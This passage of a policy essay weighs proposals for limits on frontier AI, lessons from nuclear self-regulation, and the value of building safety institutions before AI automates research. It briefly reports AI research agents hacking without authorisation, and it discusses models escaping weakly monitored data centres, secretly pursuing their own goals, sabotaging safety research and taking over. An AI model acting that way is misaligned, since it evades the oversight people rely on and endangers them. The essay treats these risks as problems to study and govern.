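However, companies' scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models make the same total prediction error, 1,000, on the same document, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their scores, measured as error per token, are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but companies also use different test documents. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*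 points out. Microsoft's AI chief has said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

The measure also leaves out improvements from later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed much of the progress in reasoning during those years. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and would use other measurements too. An independent body could test all the companies' models on the same secret documents, and also on reasoning and AI research.

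In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman build on this proposal. They want safeguards at each threshold and changing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, even if it seems perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control what they cannot understand. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

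They do not say who would check that companies kept to the limits or what would happen to a company that ignored them. According to Diario TI, the main difference from Amodei's plan is who decides, since OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies and Amodei relies on law. Agreements between competitors to restrict what they build can cause antitrust problems, so even OpenAI's version might need government approval.

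### Objections to binding limits

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan would help established companies, which can afford large legal teams and could shape the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that the plan does little to restrain the officials who could stop AI. Amodei does propose a defined administrative process, and in June he asked for safeguards against political favouritism, but good procedures would not prevent every abuse.

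The complaint about established companies applies most to costs that do not depend on a company's size, such as audits and embedded assessors. It applies less to the waiting period. If the wait covered only models that advanced the frontier, smaller companies behind it could keep working while the leaders waited.

Foreign competition is a more serious objection to the wait. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By Lifland's estimates, a 60–90 day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by up to about five months. That is most of a six-month lead but less than half of a 12-month one. American companies may therefore be able to stay ahead despite the proposed wait, but the years of slowdown that Lifland wants would require an agreement with China. Amodei would also use export controls to slow Chinese companies down.

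The Trump administration is the most immediate obstacle. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. In December 2025, he had already ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Amodei credits a later executive order with moving incrementally towards a greater government role, but the administration has not endorsed a power to block training.

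A federal law could make the rules weaker than they are now. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could pass modest national requirements and remove stronger state ones. Amodei wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. He also opposes letting companies use compliance as a defence against claims for harm they negligently caused.

### What made self-regulation work in nuclear power

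Without a federal law, the main national arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September. The accord is voluntary, and NPR describes it as nonbinding. Self-regulation has lasted for decades in the American nuclear industry, but that example also suggests it may need substantial outside support.

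After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in March 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Teams that include experts from other power companies inspect each plant roughly every two years, and INPO then rates the plant. The ratings are confidential, but chief executives see how their plants compare, so a poor rating is embarrassing.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the system, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to make the necessary changes. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe assessment of the company's management, and its top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more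 effect once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

Insurance gives operators another reason to listen to INPO. An industry-owned insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so an operator can save money by improving its rating. If the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible operator's own insurance, federal law may also require every operator to contribute more than $150 million per reactor. The companies also knew that another accident could turn the public against all nuclear plants, including well-run ones.

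AI companies have parts of a similar system. METR already inspects several of them, and the Accord calls for outside auditors. But no American regulator can routinely stop a dangerous training run the way the nuclear regulator can close a plant. AI companies also do not have to insure one another's accidents. California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, although Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed unauthorised hacking by their models.

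AI companies also compete more directly than the power companies did in 1979, when most had regional monopolies and could share their operating methods without losing customers. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study reflect that competition. A confidential inspector could partly solve this problem by comparing companies without sharing their methods. If the companies also had to contribute to a common fund for serious accidents, each would have a financial reason to want the others to keep their research agents under control.

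## Is it worth building safety institutions before research is automated?

Building safety institutions early is probably worthwhile, especially those that a company cannot dissolve on its own, mainly because AI may soon do most AI safety research. People's early work will then matter partly because it created the rules, trained staff and legal powers that shape how AI does that research, all of which take a long time to create.

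### The safe-automation window

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in AI development, where AI systems are capable enough to improve safety dramatically but have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the safeguards around them. The safe-automation window is the time AI spends in this range. Its length depends partly on the safeguards, because a model that could escape from a badly monitored data centre might be unable to escape from a well-monitored one.

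A longer window would be valuable because AI could do a lot of research in it. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt made an optimistic estimate. He imagined a year in which AI triples the rate of research work, followed by a year in which it multiplies the rate by ten, and assumed that delays and precautions would halve the benefit. Safety researchers would gain about six extra years' worth of work, five of them from the second year. Each month of that second year would add about five months' worth, so a six-week delay would add almost seven months' worth if it actually lengthened that period. But the extra work only helps if people can trust the AI systems not to sabotage the research.

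AI may already be nearing the point where it becomes very useful for speeding up safety work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, puts that point roughly where AI triples the rate of AI research labour. METR's estimates imply that Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 was about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If labour and computing power matter equally, a company would need about 2.6 times as much labour to get the same speed-up.

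Greenblatt and Larsen's plan assumes a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company keeps improving its models until they are capable enough to take over safety research, then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do worse by pushing past the right stopping point and letting AI take over gradually without a deliberate decision. Even if a company followed the plan, they write, "arguably the most likely outcome" would be a takeover by misaligned AI.

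There may also be no usable window. Carlsmith worries that AI could become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, the window could be too short, or people could fail to get good safety work out of the models. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone, because much of the research is hard to supervise. Carlsmith is more hopeful, and writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people have "a real shot".

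### What early work is still worth doing?

AI may make some early work redundant. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about extremely rapid AI-driven progress, gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI will soon search much faster, the early effort matters only until then. The same could be true of some of today's alignment research.

Rules for using AI could stay valuable longer than early research. Suppose a company's agents do 500 research-years of work during the window. A rule that raised the share devoted to safety from 10% to 20% would add 50 research-years of safety work, as much as ten people could do in five years. Early research would still matter if people learned from it which questions to give the agents and how to recognise a bad answer.

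### A simple model

The value of building an institution early depends on three things:

value = chance of a usable window × chance that the institution survives into it × risk it removes there

An institution survives, in this sense, if it still affects what companies do. Norland's unchanged rule would not count.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a usable window is 0.5 and that a working institution would lower the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points during that window. If the institution has a 0.2 chance of surviving, the expected reduction in risk is 0.5 × 0.2 × 5, or 0.5 percentage points. Raising its chance of surviving to 0.6 triples the reduction to 1.5 points.

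To have the same effect without improving the rule's chance of lasting, a better design would have to remove 15 points of risk instead of 5. Even a guaranteed window would raise the value to only 1 point. A fairly good rule that lasts can therefore be worth more than an excellent one that a company soon drops.

Multiplying chances also shows why plans that depend on many conditions are fragile. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan needs. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the plan would have only a 43% chance of success. Backup institutions improve the odds. If three institutions each have a 20% chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 49%. Three voluntary promises by the same company would not be independent, though, because the same competitive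 pressure could lead it to drop all three.

### When waiting changes the window

The model treats the window and the institution's survival as independent, but a commitment to wait can lengthen the window. To include this effect, suppose AI safety research in a usable window lowers the risk by 10 points without the institution and by 15 with it. The table shows what happens if a surviving commitment also changes the chance of a usable window, which is otherwise 50%.

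| Chance of a usable window if the commitment survives | Risk removed if it does not survive | Risk removed if it survives | Value with a 0.2 chance of survival | Value with a 0.6 chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as before | 5 points | 7.5 points | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 60% | 5 points | 9 points | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 40% | 5 points | 6 points | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |

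The chance might fall to 40% if a careful company waited and a reckless rival overtook it. If the chance fell below a third, the commitment would do more harm than good. A rule that binds all the leading companies is therefore much safer than one that binds only the most careful.

Competition also links the chance of a usable window to the chance that the institution survives. Suppose a calm world and a racing world are equally likely. In the calm world, a usable window has an 80% chance and the institution has a 90% chance of surviving. In the racing world, those chances are 20% and 30%. The averages are still 50% and 60%, but the chance of getting both is 39%, rather than the 30% the simple model gives. Of those 39 percentage points, 36 come from the calm world, where companies might have been careful anyway, so an institution designed to survive a race is worth more than the average suggests.

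Carlsmith considers whether restraint before the window makes restraint during it harder or easier. If a company can delay for only a limited time, it should save most of that time for the window, when AI can use it. But early restraint can give companies practice at cooperating, build the necessary systems and make later limits more politically acceptable. He thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races ahead and promises to slow down at the last moment.

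In 2026, Anthropic gave up part of its lead by withholding Mythos, which left it with less lead for later delays. But OpenAI's slowdown that August led to monitoring requirements that remained after training resumed. Short early pauses therefore seem most useful when they lead to lasting changes that make the next pause easier or less necessary.

### Acting before a crisis

Forethought argues for starting early, even if a very capable AI could later help. Rules made now can last a long time. The last major international agreement on outer space has remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. New institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and people need time to learn enough to make good decisions. AI would not necessarily make these processes much faster.

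Some agreements are also easier to reach before anyone knows which company will lead. A company with a 20% chance of leading the industry might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits to a 20% chance of all of them. It might also accept a rule that whoever leads must pause for outside tests, because the rule would protect it if a rival took the lead. Once a company is clearly ahead, it has less reason to agree to either arrangement.

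However, a crisis can produce an institution quickly. The American nuclear industry set up its inspection body nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Reactors changed little in that time, but Anthropic, at 1.9 times its old pace, would make about 17 months' worth of progress in nine months. The nuclear industry also had experienced engineers who could become inspectors. Starting early matters more in a field that changes quickly and has few such people.

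Researchers have another reason to act soon, since their influence over companies may disappear when AI can replace them. Forethought suggests that they form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for organisations that cross agreed red lines. Such a union would help most if it secured something that outlasts its members' bargaining power, such as a law or a long contract with outside assessors.

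Forethought also argues that much of this preparation costs little if rapid AI progress never comes. That is true of training assessors or improving measurements, but less true of a long pause in AI training, which could be very expensive for the company.

### Why not rely on voluntary norms?

Greenblatt argues that companies will not stop for long just because they cannot show that their AI is safe. If, within four years, companies build AI that outperforms top human experts, he gives them less than a 20% chance of making a demanding safety case. Such a case would perhaps have to show that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe was below 0.25%.

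Part of the difficulty is security against the most capable state hackers, and part is ruling out that a model is secretly working towards its own goals. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, Greenblatt might still put the chance that it is doing so at around 3%. The company would then need to cut the risk roughly twelvefold to reach 0.25%. Pausing until it managed this could take many years and would end its ability to compete.

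He does not think a company that is more responsible than its rivals should usually make that sacrifice, because it could use its own powerful AI to reduce the danger from others. He therefore expects careful companies to behave much like the rest, with short delays and moderate spending on safety. The pauses of 2026 mostly fit this prediction. His view that companies had little interest in coordinating is out of date, since Amodei and Altman have both proposed shared limits.

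His argument is strongest against institutions that depend on a voluntary pause of several years, and weaker against measures a company can take while it competes, such as monitoring agents or letting an assessor examine a training run. These measures are more likely to survive, although each may remove less risk.

If voluntary restraint is unreliable, binding law is an obvious alternative. The most ambitious version is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, and describe roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. One of the scenario's writers says in a discussion of it that people would have "a huge amount of time" with AI of about human ability. This would make the window for building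 safety institutions much longer, but the American government has not endorsed even a power to block training.

Greenblatt doubted that governments would act strongly enough if AI advanced quickly. He prefers technical work that produces clear evidence of danger or shows which safety methods work best. He thinks a test is much less useful if a bad result would not change what anyone does. This is a good way to choose technical projects, but someone must also have the power to act on a clear warning. Technical work and legal powers are therefore more useful together than separately.

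### Rules that fit the wrong technology

People who design an institution too early may guess wrong about what it will have to control. The companies' first promises, for example, focused on testing before release, but research models became important before anyone sold them. Carlsmith lists starting too early as a possible problem with using AI for safety, because a slightly more capable model might do the same work far more efficiently. Forethought sees limited value in preparing now for technologies that will probably arrive late, such as nanotechnology, except for having some people develop expertise in them.

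The remedy is for laws to be specific about an agency's authority and flexible about its methods. A law that requires a particular multiple-choice test becomes useless once every model gets full marks. If the law instead lets an agency inspect any model used for AI research, it could work even for systems that nobody has invented yet, because the agency could update its tests without needing new powers from lawmakers.

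Officials or executives can use flexibility to weaken a rule. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by keeping an old test in force until an independent body approved a replacement. Companies could then replace outdated tests without going untested in the meantime.

### What depends least on goodwill?

Some early work remains useful even if company leaders later lose interest in safety:

| Early work | What would remain | What could still go wrong |
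|---|---|---|
| Training assessors | Skills and knowledge of how AI companies work | Companies deny them access or hire them away |
| Developing measurement methods | Published tests and records of how fast research used to be | Models outgrow the tests, or companies stop providing data |
| Creating legal powers | Duties that a company cannot rewrite | A government repeals the law or does not use it |
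| Securing access now | Contractual rights to see models, data and staff | The contract ends early or leaves out important systems |

Legal powers depend least on companies' goodwill, but they only work if politicians are willing to use them and experts can interpret the evidence. Measurement methods can be the easiest to preserve, because anyone can copy a published test. Some measurements have to start now, because once nobody does AI research without AI, it will be much harder to establish how fast people worked without it, and estimates of the speed-up will be less reliable.

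Governments can also prepare to use AI themselves. Forethought notes that American and British civil servants who work on sensitive matters cannot easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Governments could revise their purchasing and confidentiality rules and train staff now, so that regulators already have permission to use AI tools when they have to review thousands of automated experiments.

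Access that a company has already granted is the least secure of the four, but assessors can use it immediately. The length of the contract matters as much as the amount of access. An agreement that lets assessors examine one training run at any time until the end of 2028 may protect people better than full access that the company can withdraw next month.
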